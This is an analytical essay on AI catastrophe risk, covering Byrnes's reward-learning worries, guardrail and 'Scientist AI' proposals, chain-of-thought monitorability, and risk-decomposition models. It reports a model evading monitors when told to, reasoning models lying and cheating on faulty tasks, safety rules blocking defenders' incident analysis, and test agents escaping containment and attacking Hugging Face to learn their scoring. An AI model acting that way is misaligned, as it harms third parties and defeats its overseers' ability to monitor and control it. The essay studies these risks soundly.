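Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because human brains also learn from reward and most people still care about others. He believes the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers could write something similar for an AI. They would also have an advantage over evolution because they could write the AI's innate drives directly. Evolution could shape human desires only by selecting for innate drives, which then shaped each person's desires during life.

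Nobody yet knows what reward function to write. Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward, which depends only on what a system visibly does, can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". He suspects that the brain's social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. If he is right, developers need both the right rule for rewarding a system's thoughts and a reliable way to read those thoughts while it learns.

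He also thinks a superintelligence could care about more than the final outcome, while he reads Yudkowsky as expecting it to care about little else. An AI that wants people to have power eventually might imprison them for their own safety, take over the world and hand them control afterwards. An AI that wants people to keep control continuously would have to let them switch it off.

A commenter on the post doubted that such preferences would last. The commenter argued that an AI with a strong aversion to killing might build a successor without it if that served its other goals, just as someone disgusted by insects may be happy for another person to pick them up. Byrnes replied that a preference about the state of the world, such as one for people keeping control, would apply to successors too.

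Human kindness is some evidence that reward-driven minds can be safe to live with. But people developed kindness among others of roughly equal strength who could punish betrayal, and people with great power have often been cruel. A brain-like AGI with ordinary human motives would be less alarming than the one Byrnes expects by default, but giving it control of the world would still be risky.

### Guardrails, and AI without goals

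LeCun's answer is to make an AI's objectives explicit. In a design he set out in 2022 and has since called objective-driven AI, a planner uses a world model to find the action with the lowest predicted cost. In a simplified form, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left[\,T(s_a) + \sum_i w_i\,G_i(s_a)\right]$$

Here $s_a$ is the predicted result of action $a$, and $T$ measures how far that result is from completing the task. Each $G_i$ is a guardrail that measures some harm, and $w_i$ is its weight. Developers could change a guardrail without retraining the whole system, and a clever prompt couldn't easily bypass a guardrail that applied to every plan. These are advantages over LLMs, whose good behaviour depends on the same parameters as everything else they do.

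The difficulty is measuring harm. If the compression in a JEPA world model discards a detail that matters to people's safety, the guardrails can't take it into account. A planner can also find any remaining errors as it searches for plans. If a guardrail mistakenly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a system that considers five harmful plans will probably never find one that passes. A planner that considers a million will find about a hundred, and will choose one if it does the task better than every harmless plan. In his reply to "The Era of Experience", Byrnes groups LeCun with Silver and Sutton as pioneers who treat an unsolved problem as straightforward.

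Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid giving AI goals at all. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no preference about what happened, so it would have no reason to protect itself or acquire resources. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, so that software could block the action if that probability exceeded some limit.

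The general argument that long-term goals produce dangerous subgoals does not apply to an AI that only makes predictions. But an accurate predictor is most of what a planner needs. A user could ask it which action is most likely to make a company rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop, and the program and predictor together would be an agent with a long-term goal. Since customers want AI that does work for them, someone would probably write that program unless rules or the system's owners prevented it.

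Byrnes would also question whether such a system could do original science. He thinks progress beyond human knowledge requires choosing which ideas to pursue, and that this choice has to depend on a desired outcome. Human scientists do choose experiments with a purpose in mind, but the purpose can be as narrow as reducing uncertainty about one question. It's unclear whether a system with only such narrow purposes could do all human cognitive work. If it couldn't, it would be a safer tool than AGI, but it wouldn't be AGI itself.

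### Whether people can read the reasoning

Another safety advantage of LLMs is that people or other models can check their written reasoning, the "chain of thought", for signs of deception. This reasoning helped investigators reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*). The advantage may not last, because it depends on how these models happen to work. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

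OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which reports the decline at most output lengths.

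Astra's design may be part of the explanation. An ordinary reasoning model writes each step as text and reads it back before the next one. Kahn says that Astra partly uses a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same group of layers several times without writing anything in between. People can't read what passes through the loop. In some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, so companies have a strong reason to use them. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

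Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. They could do so without replacing LLMs. A heavily looped LLM could be as hard to read as the brain-like system Byrnes expects, which would have no particular reason to think in words.

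Astra is therefore good evidence that LLMs can lose a feature that makes them safer as they improve. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is responsible, because OpenAI changed the architecture at the same time and doesn't separate the effects of the two. Byrnes relies on other evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning, mainly reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier LLMs. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted training models on faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

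Astra's other results are more encouraging. OpenAI reports that it respects security boundaries better than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Companies can evidently improve behaviour while they make models more capable. But flags count only the misbehaviour that monitors notice. If monitors had caught 80% of it in Sol and only 40% in Astra, the number of flags would have halved even if both models misbehaved equally often. The true figures are unknown, and monitors can also check what a model does without reading its reasoning. Still, a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is harder to monitor.

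### Speed, and the number of builders

A dangerous system is easier to stop if people first see weaker versions of it misbehave. With LLMs, takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it) has so far seemed likely to be fairly gradual, because each improvement has required a great deal of computation and engineering. Byrnes's "brain in a box" scenario would leave little time for warnings. He expects a new kind of AI to need so little work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence that it would be able to take over before anyone had deployed it.

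In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a smoother transition from LLMs to a successor, through weaker versions of the successor and hybrids with LLMs. He agrees that the successor could pose very different alignment problems, but expects many current safety methods to carry over, including training on human ratings and tools for examining a network's internals.

Byrnes thinks training on ratings would transfer badly from LLMs to brain-like systems. In an LLM it only adjusts behaviour that pretraining has already produced, whereas in a brain-like system it would have to build the behaviour from nothing. That takes much stronger optimisation, which exploits mistakes in the model that imitates the raters. An LLM pushed too hard in this way tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as repeating one word, but a capable planner might find a way to fool its raters. A system that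 kept learning after deployment would also be hard to supervise. If it had spent six months building a company, another AI couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned.

The amount of computation a system needs affects how many people can build it. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier LLM. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the new paradigm was known. Assuming independent risks, if five companies each had a 1% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the total chance would be about 5%. If 10,000 builders each had a 0.1% chance, at least one release would be practically certain. More builders could also mean more systems for defence, but Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to take control before others could respond.

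| Route | Main source of motives | Readable reasoning | Takeoff | Likely builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs that mostly imitate | Human text | Largely | Probably gradual | A few rich companies |
| LLMs with much more reinforcement learning | Human text and reward | Partly, and declining in Astra | Gradual unless AI research accelerates itself | A few rich companies |
| Brain-like or experience-based agents | Reward | No reason to expect it | Sudden for Byrnes, gradual for Greenblatt | A few companies at first, perhaps thousands later |
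| LeCun's planners | Written objectives and guardrails | Objectives yes, predictions no | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | None intended | Explanations by design | Depends on whether people turn it into an agent | Unknown |

The entries for systems that don't exist are mostly predictions based on design sketches. Even for LLMs, the number of builders could grow quickly as chips and algorithms improve.

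### Which conclusions about danger carry over

The orthogonality thesis applies to every route in the table, and any system with long-term goals has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Businesses want AI that can run long projects without supervision, whatever technology it uses. The general argument would therefore still apply if LLMs stalled and a different kind of autonomous agent replaced them. That argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, because the likelihood also depends on the agent's motives, how well people can examine it and whether anyone could stop it.

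Today's LLMs probably get much of their good behaviour from human text, so that behaviour doesn't carry over to a system that learns from reward alone. Someone who expects AGI to be safe because Claude seems nice should become more worried if they learn that AGI won't be an LLM. Byrnes is nearly certain that a system that learns from reward alone would be ruthless, but his conclusion doesn't apply to every successor to LLMs. It depends on the reward containing nothing like human social instincts, and people might add something like them before anyone builds the system.

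Byrnes rejects the argument that AGI should be built from LLMs because they are safer. He thinks developers could succeed only by adding reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would make LLMs resemble the systems he fears. Even if LLM-based AGI were safe, he adds, it might invent the more dangerous kind. A stall in LLM scaling would be a better reason to worry less if the systems that replaced LLMs had no long-term goals, as Bengio proposes, and if people could be relied on not to add them.

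## Dangers that remain if AI never becomes general

Many dangers that people call "AGI risk" don't require AGI, so they would remain even if AI stopped improving at about its December 2026 level and nobody ever found a successor to LLMs. This scenario is still the hardest case for anyone who says the danger doesn't depend on scaling, because the general argument for loss of control is about machines that plan better than people, and nobody would have built one.

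| Danger | In a permanent stall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself into a superintelligence and takes over | Vanishes | The stall rules it out |
| AI replaces nearly all human work, and people lose their bargaining power | Shrinks | Existing AI can do only some jobs |
| AI agents act against their operators' wishes | Shrinks | They can do damage, but people can still stop them |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Survives, at an unknown size | Nobody knows how much 2026 models help |
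| Cyberattacks | Survives | Existing models can already carry them out |
| Mass persuasion and fraud | Survives | Existing models already persuade better than experts |
| Surveillance and concentration of power | Survives | People cause these, with AI as a tool |

### How a frozen ability spreads

Even if the best models never improved, more people could afford to use them each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that running costs fall at least fourfold a year, with better chips cutting them about 1.5-fold and more efficient software about threefold. At a fourfold yearly fall, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. One of their examples of work that could become cheap is finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafting the patches. Attackers and defenders would both want to find those holes.

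The estimate assumes that engineers keep finding savings after the models have stopped improving. A stall that drove away investors could slow this work. If the savings came only from better chips, the $1 billion workload would still cost $88 million after six years. The estimate also assumes that the workload stays the same, which is doubtful in a contest, because both sides may respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it. If better defences meant that an attack needed four times as much computation each year, the attack would never get cheaper.

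Companies can also refuse dangerous requests as long as their best models run only on their own servers. They lose that control once someone publishes an equally good model that anyone can download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. If closed models stopped improving in December 2026 and downloadable models caught up at the same pace, anyone could download a model with equivalent hacking ability by the middle of 2027.

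### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts. By May, the institute found that a newer version had finished it in six of ten. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

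The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

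The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than intended. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to detect and respond to an intruder. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the tools for protection already exist and only the urgency is new.

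An attack already costs only $168, too little to deter attackers, so the spread of models without safeguards matters more than falling prices. If AI progress stalled, defenders would eventually benefit, because they could use the same models to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, and attackers would never get a better model to find what the search had missed. Organisations with old systems that they can't patch would be the most exposed, and might remain so for many years.

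Some people thought the earlier claims about Mythos were hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. That may be a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but defenders are worse off if two companies have the ability rather than one.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then practised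 against the AI still couldn't match it.

The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Without that limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. So the AI seems to win by supplying more material faster, which doesn't require general intelligence and would still be possible if AI progress stalled.

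In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to chat for 14 minutes. To have a lasting effect, a campaign might need to talk to the same people many times. Cheap AI would make that affordable, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

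### Help with dangerous biology

The evidence is weaker for biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best LLMs of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

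With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a considerable benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with LLMs also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in doing things by hand.

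LLMs help novices much more with biology on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. People who judge the danger by such tests alone will probably overestimate it, because the tests leave out the difficulty of laboratory work. Cheaper models would not remove that difficulty. However, a freeze in December 2026 would preserve models considerably better than those in the laboratory trial, and we can't infer from the trial how much those models would help.

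### Agents that act without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

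Nobody asked for the attack, so it belongs with the dangers people usually associate with AGI, although these systems fell short of AGI. It also didn't require an ambitious goal, since the agents attacked a company unrelated to the test just to get a good score.

The damage was limited. The attackers stole internal credentials, but Hugging Face saw no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company cancelled the stolen credentials, brought in outside specialists and informed the police. Companies respond to human hackers in the same way. Less reassuringly, OpenAI says it did not find out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that had ended on July 13.

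Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* warns against inflated claims about such events. OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but containment mattered only because the agents did something nobody wanted. If AI progress stalled permanently, developers would have years to learn how to contain models that no longer changed. But by then many more people would be running such models, some carelessly.

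### Millions of roughly human-level systems

Enough machines as clever as people might cause a catastrophe even if none were cleverer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, call this "supernumerosity". They imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling weapons and large parts of the economy. If those AIs' interests conflicted with ours, the competition could destroy us.

The argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require AGI, since the scenario begins with AI companies building it. Running enough agents would be easy. If a fixed budget could run four times as many agents each year, one that runs a million today would run about a billion in five years. But existing agents would also have to become reliable enough to manage companies and armies for months or years. People would have to give them that control, and the agents would need some reason to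 act together against us.

A thousand copies of one model might all make the same bad decision on the same day because they have the same parameters. A thousand human managers would be unlikely to do that. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can also coordinate without permission, but they don't do so automatically, since about 500 agents stayed out of it.

People might also give control to AI systems that aren't ready for it, perhaps because their competitors had done so. They could make this mistake with existing AI. The result would more likely be a serious breakdown than a takeover, since systems that fail at long tasks would also have trouble holding on to power. The mistake would threaten humanity's survival only if people put AI in charge of something like nuclear weapons and left themselves no way to intervene.

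### Superhuman in a few fields

A system could also be far better than people at a few things and very bad at the rest. How dangerous it is depends on the field. Chess programs have been like this for decades and hurt nobody. Hacking, persuasion and biology are more worrying, and a person who wants to do harm can supply the abilities the AI lacks.

An attack usually needs several things to go right, however. Suppose it has five steps and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance at each. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If AI makes one step certain, the chance rises tenfold to one in 10,000, which is still small, and an AI that is even better at that step adds little. The risk to society also depends on how many people try, and cheap AI may encourage more attempts.

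Existing AI would therefore have to help with more of the steps before it made a catastrophe likely. In a cyberattack, it would have to evade skilled defenders and do lasting physical damage, and Zero Energy tested neither. In biology, someone would still have to do the laboratory work. Cappelen and colleagues count a technical plateau as a way for humanity to survive only if it leaves AI too weak to destroy us, whether it acts by itself or is used by terrorists. If AI stalled at its 2026 level, it would probably be too weak to destroy us by itself, but we know too little about biological misuse to be sure that terrorists couldn't use it to do so.

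### The case that these are ordinary problems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can handle such dangers much as it has handled those of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. They expect AI's effects to take decades too, even if the models keep improving, which would give institutions time to adapt. Institutions would have more time if AI progress stalled permanently.

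In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, but email filters and secure browsers can stop phishing whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, they recommend checks on people who buy the necessary materials. They also warn that restricting AI can hurt defenders. This happened at Hugging Face when staff tried to analyse an attack with leading models. The models' safety rules blocked the work, so the staff used another model, GLM.

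Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They expect that an AI will have to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up early. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concludes of preparing for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor worry more about inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that "normal" does not mean adapting will be easy.

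Their argument is strongest if AI progress stalls permanently, because institutions would then face a fixed set of abilities instead of a new set every few months. But slow adoption protects us less from criminals, who don't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a regulator before they use a new tool. The essay also places AI's risks mainly in deployment rather than development, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to use them for real work.

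*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that some of the essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting have already failed or soon will. It calls biology the most concrete catastrophic risk. Ordinary institutions also have the least room for error in biology. They usually improve by learning from accidents, as aviation regulators do after a crash. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials within days, but no one can recall a virus that has started to spread, so checks on materials and laboratories would have to work before the first serious attack.

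## Separating the date of AGI from the probability of catastrophe

An estimate of the risk of catastrophe by some year $T$ has to combine a timeline with conditional risk:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t \le T} p_t\, c_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that AGI arrives in year $t$, and $c_t$ is the conditional risk, the probability that AGI arriving in that year causes a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives in 2035, and a 10% chance that AGI built in 2035 causes a catastrophe, that year adds half a percentage point to the total probability of catastrophe.

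The formula assigns the risk to the year AGI arrives, though the catastrophe might come later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord suggested that even a superintelligence might need six months to 20 years to become as competent as a senior professional, depending on the job. The formula also omits the risk from AI that never becomes general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says such AI could still threaten humanity's survival.

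Suppose AGI is certain to arrive eventually and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it does. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives by 2060, the risk of catastrophe is 8% by 2060 and 2% afterward. If a stall in LLM progress lowers the chance of arrival by 2060 to 50%, the risk is 5% by 2060 and 5% afterward. The delay would give people more years of life before the danger, which is valuable, but the total risk would still be 10% because AGI would be no safer when it arrived.

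Suppose that people's preparations halve conditional risk every 20 years, starting from 10% today. AGI would carry a risk of 8.4% if it arrived in five years and 4.2% if it arrived in 25, so a 20-year delay would halve the total risk. The delay makes AGI safer in this example only because people keep preparing, so anyone who counts on that effect can't also cite the delay as a reason to stop. Conditional risk could also rise with time, for instance if cheaper chips let thousands of groups build AGI instead of a handful.

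### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, to show how the parts fit together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that LLMs are enough for AGI, in which case it arrives by 2060. If they aren't enough, there is a 60% chance that a successor becomes AGI by 2060. Conditional risk is 10% either way. The total risk by 2060 is then

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10\% = 8\%$$

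If we learned for certain that LLMs fall short, only the successor would be left, and the risk would be $0.6 \times 10\% = 6\%$. So decisive news against LLMs would remove a quarter of the risk by 2060. The result changes if the successor is more or less dangerous than an LLM-based AGI:

| Conditional risk from a successor | Total risk by 2060 before the news | Total risk by 2060 after the news |
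|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% | 12% |

In the last row, learning that LLMs will not suffice for AGI raises the total probability of catastrophe. The total rises if the successor's chance of arriving, multiplied by its conditional risk, is more than the conditional risk of LLMs, and falls if it is less. Here the product equals the conditional risk of LLMs when the successor's conditional risk is about 17%. The 50% chance that LLMs suffice affects the size of the change but not its direction.

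The effect of a stall also depends on the date by which we measure the risk. Suppose LLMs would become AGI by 2035 if they can do so at all, and a successor has only a 20% chance of arriving by then. If the conditional risk is again 10% for both, the risk by 2035 is 6% before the news of a stall and 2% afterwards. On these numbers, a stall would make the next ten years much safer, but we can't assume that the risk over several decades would fall by as much.

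### Which numbers people dispute

People who expect LLMs to keep improving until they become AGI would put the figure above 50%. They don't expect the bad news, so they have little reason to argue about what would follow from it.

Someone who thinks LLMs are the only promising route would lower the 60%. If a successor had just a 10% chance of arriving by 2060, the risk after the news would be 1%, and it would be reasonable to infer from "LLMs will stall" that "the danger is small for now." But such a low probability is a claim about all AI research over more than three decades, and the weaknesses of LLMs are little evidence for it. The rule of thumb in the Astral Codex Ten post gives a 79% chance of another advance as large as the transformer by 2060, although that advance might not be enough for AGI.

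Others disagree about the conditional risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put it very low for every kind of AI, in which case whether LLMs succeed or fail would hardly affect the total risk. Someone who agrees with Millidge that LLM-like agents are fairly easy to align might assign them a 2% risk and leave the successor's at 10%. The risk by 2060 would then rise from 4% before the news to 6% after it.

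Byrnes disagrees with the example because he doubts that LLMs are enough and expects their successor to be more dangerous. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he writes that he would feel "slightly less concerned" about AI if he thought scaled-up LLMs were sufficient. He has kept this view as LLMs have improved. The interviewer in *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* approached him after noticing how capable and friendly Claude Code had become, and wanted to know how much this should lower an estimate of doom. Byrnes's own estimate remains high, and it concerns a qualitatively different kind of AI, so Claude Code's good behaviour has little effect on it.

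Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most extreme view of conditional risk. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement without a date, and "it" means superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. If conditional risk is close to 100%, the risk by 2060 in the example is 80% before the news and 60% after it. Someone who accepted their argument would welcome the failure of LLMs but would still have reason to worry. A critic has to dispute the conditional, because Yudkowsky and Soares can accept almost any forecast of dates.

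### Carlsmith's six premises

Splitting conditional risk into smaller steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

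| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
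| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get a risk of catastrophe by 2070 of about 5%. Only the first premise concerns when advanced AI arrives, and it doesn't mention LLMs. The other five multiply to 7.9%, which is roughly his estimate of the risk if advanced AI arrives by 2070. That figure would be higher without the 2070 deadline, since systems built in 2065 would have little time to do harm before then. If a stall in LLMs lowered the probability of the first premise to 40% and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%.

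In May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%. Shorter timelines can't fully explain the increase. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the total would have been 7.9%, or just under 10% with the point or two he added for scenarios outside the six premises. He must also have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises.

Carlsmith says that his main arguments don't require the technology to arrive in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument with the arrival of the relevant systems as a precondition and misalignment and power-seeking as further claims. But the date and the route can still affect the later steps of the argument. Carlsmith notes that the sooner such systems arrive, the more we can learn about them from present-day AI. He also thinks alignment is especially hard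 when developers train a system until it behaves well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. The third premise might therefore deserve a probability below 40% if the successor to large language models let developers set its objectives directly, and above 40% if it resembled Byrnes's brain-like AGI.

Carlsmith's estimate varies widely, from about 1% with low guesses for every premise to about 40% with high ones. He also warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to make it look less likely. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. His estimate is therefore more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. A sceptic about LLMs, for example, may differ from him only on the first premise.

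### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues approach the question from the other direction and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If alignment succeeds, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. If oversight succeeds, some powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect it and disable it. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

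$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

Each $s$ is the chance that one story comes true, assuming the earlier ones on the list have failed. "Doom" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives.

A stall in LLMs falls far short of a technical plateau in this sense, which would require a barrier that holds for thousands of years. The paper mentions the arguments that scaling can't produce planning and that human text will run out, and replies that these may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia. It also considers the deeper objection that intelligence may be a bundle of different abilities with no single scale, so that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. It answers with Bostrom's example of a mind that has the same thoughts as a person but computes a trillion times faster.

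The other stories also face difficulties. A ban would be hard to achieve because developers are in a race, and each would keep the rewards while sharing the risk with everyone. Accidents might make a ban possible, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but no accident has yet deterred people from a technology for a thousand years. Alignment could fail because AI and people would compete for scarce resources and control. Oversight has to be almost perfect because small risks add up. A 0.1% risk each year, if the years are independent, becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years.

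Cappelen and colleagues then give estimates for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

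The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their probabilities for each story differ only ninefold. The paper mistakenly applies the 6,561 figure to the chance of survival, which differs less than threefold. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Their simplest argument is that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, alignment and oversight must together have at least a 75% chance to keep the probability of doom from exceeding 5%.

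This usefully pushes optimists to say which story of survival they believe, which they often don't do when they criticise stories of catastrophe. But the 5% depends partly on how many stories there are. Adding two more, each with a 50% chance, would lower the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 1.6%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other stories but doubt that adding them would vindicate the strong optimist.

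A moderate optimist who took an LLM stall as evidence for a technical plateau might raise their estimate of the chance of a plateau from 50% to 60%, which would lower the probability of doom from 6.25% to 5%. A much larger change would be hard to justify. Over thousands of years, a delay of a few decades makes almost no difference to whether powerful AI ever arrives, and nearly all the disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

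### What surveys say about dates and extinction

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and asked about dates and extinction in separate questions. Sarma and colleagues report that between the two surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour. But the median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5% in both surveys.

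The main extinction question had no deadline, so the steady answer of 5% is consistent with researchers believing that AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. If they had thought that 13 fewer years of preparation made AGI much more dangerous, their answer should have risen. But this is weak evidence, because many people may choose 5% as a round number for something unlikely and worrying.

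The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For the tournament, AGI would count as existing if Bostrom said it did. The median superforecaster gave roughly a 75% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of human extinction caused by AI by the same date. The median AI expert gave nearly 90% for AGI and 3% for extinction.

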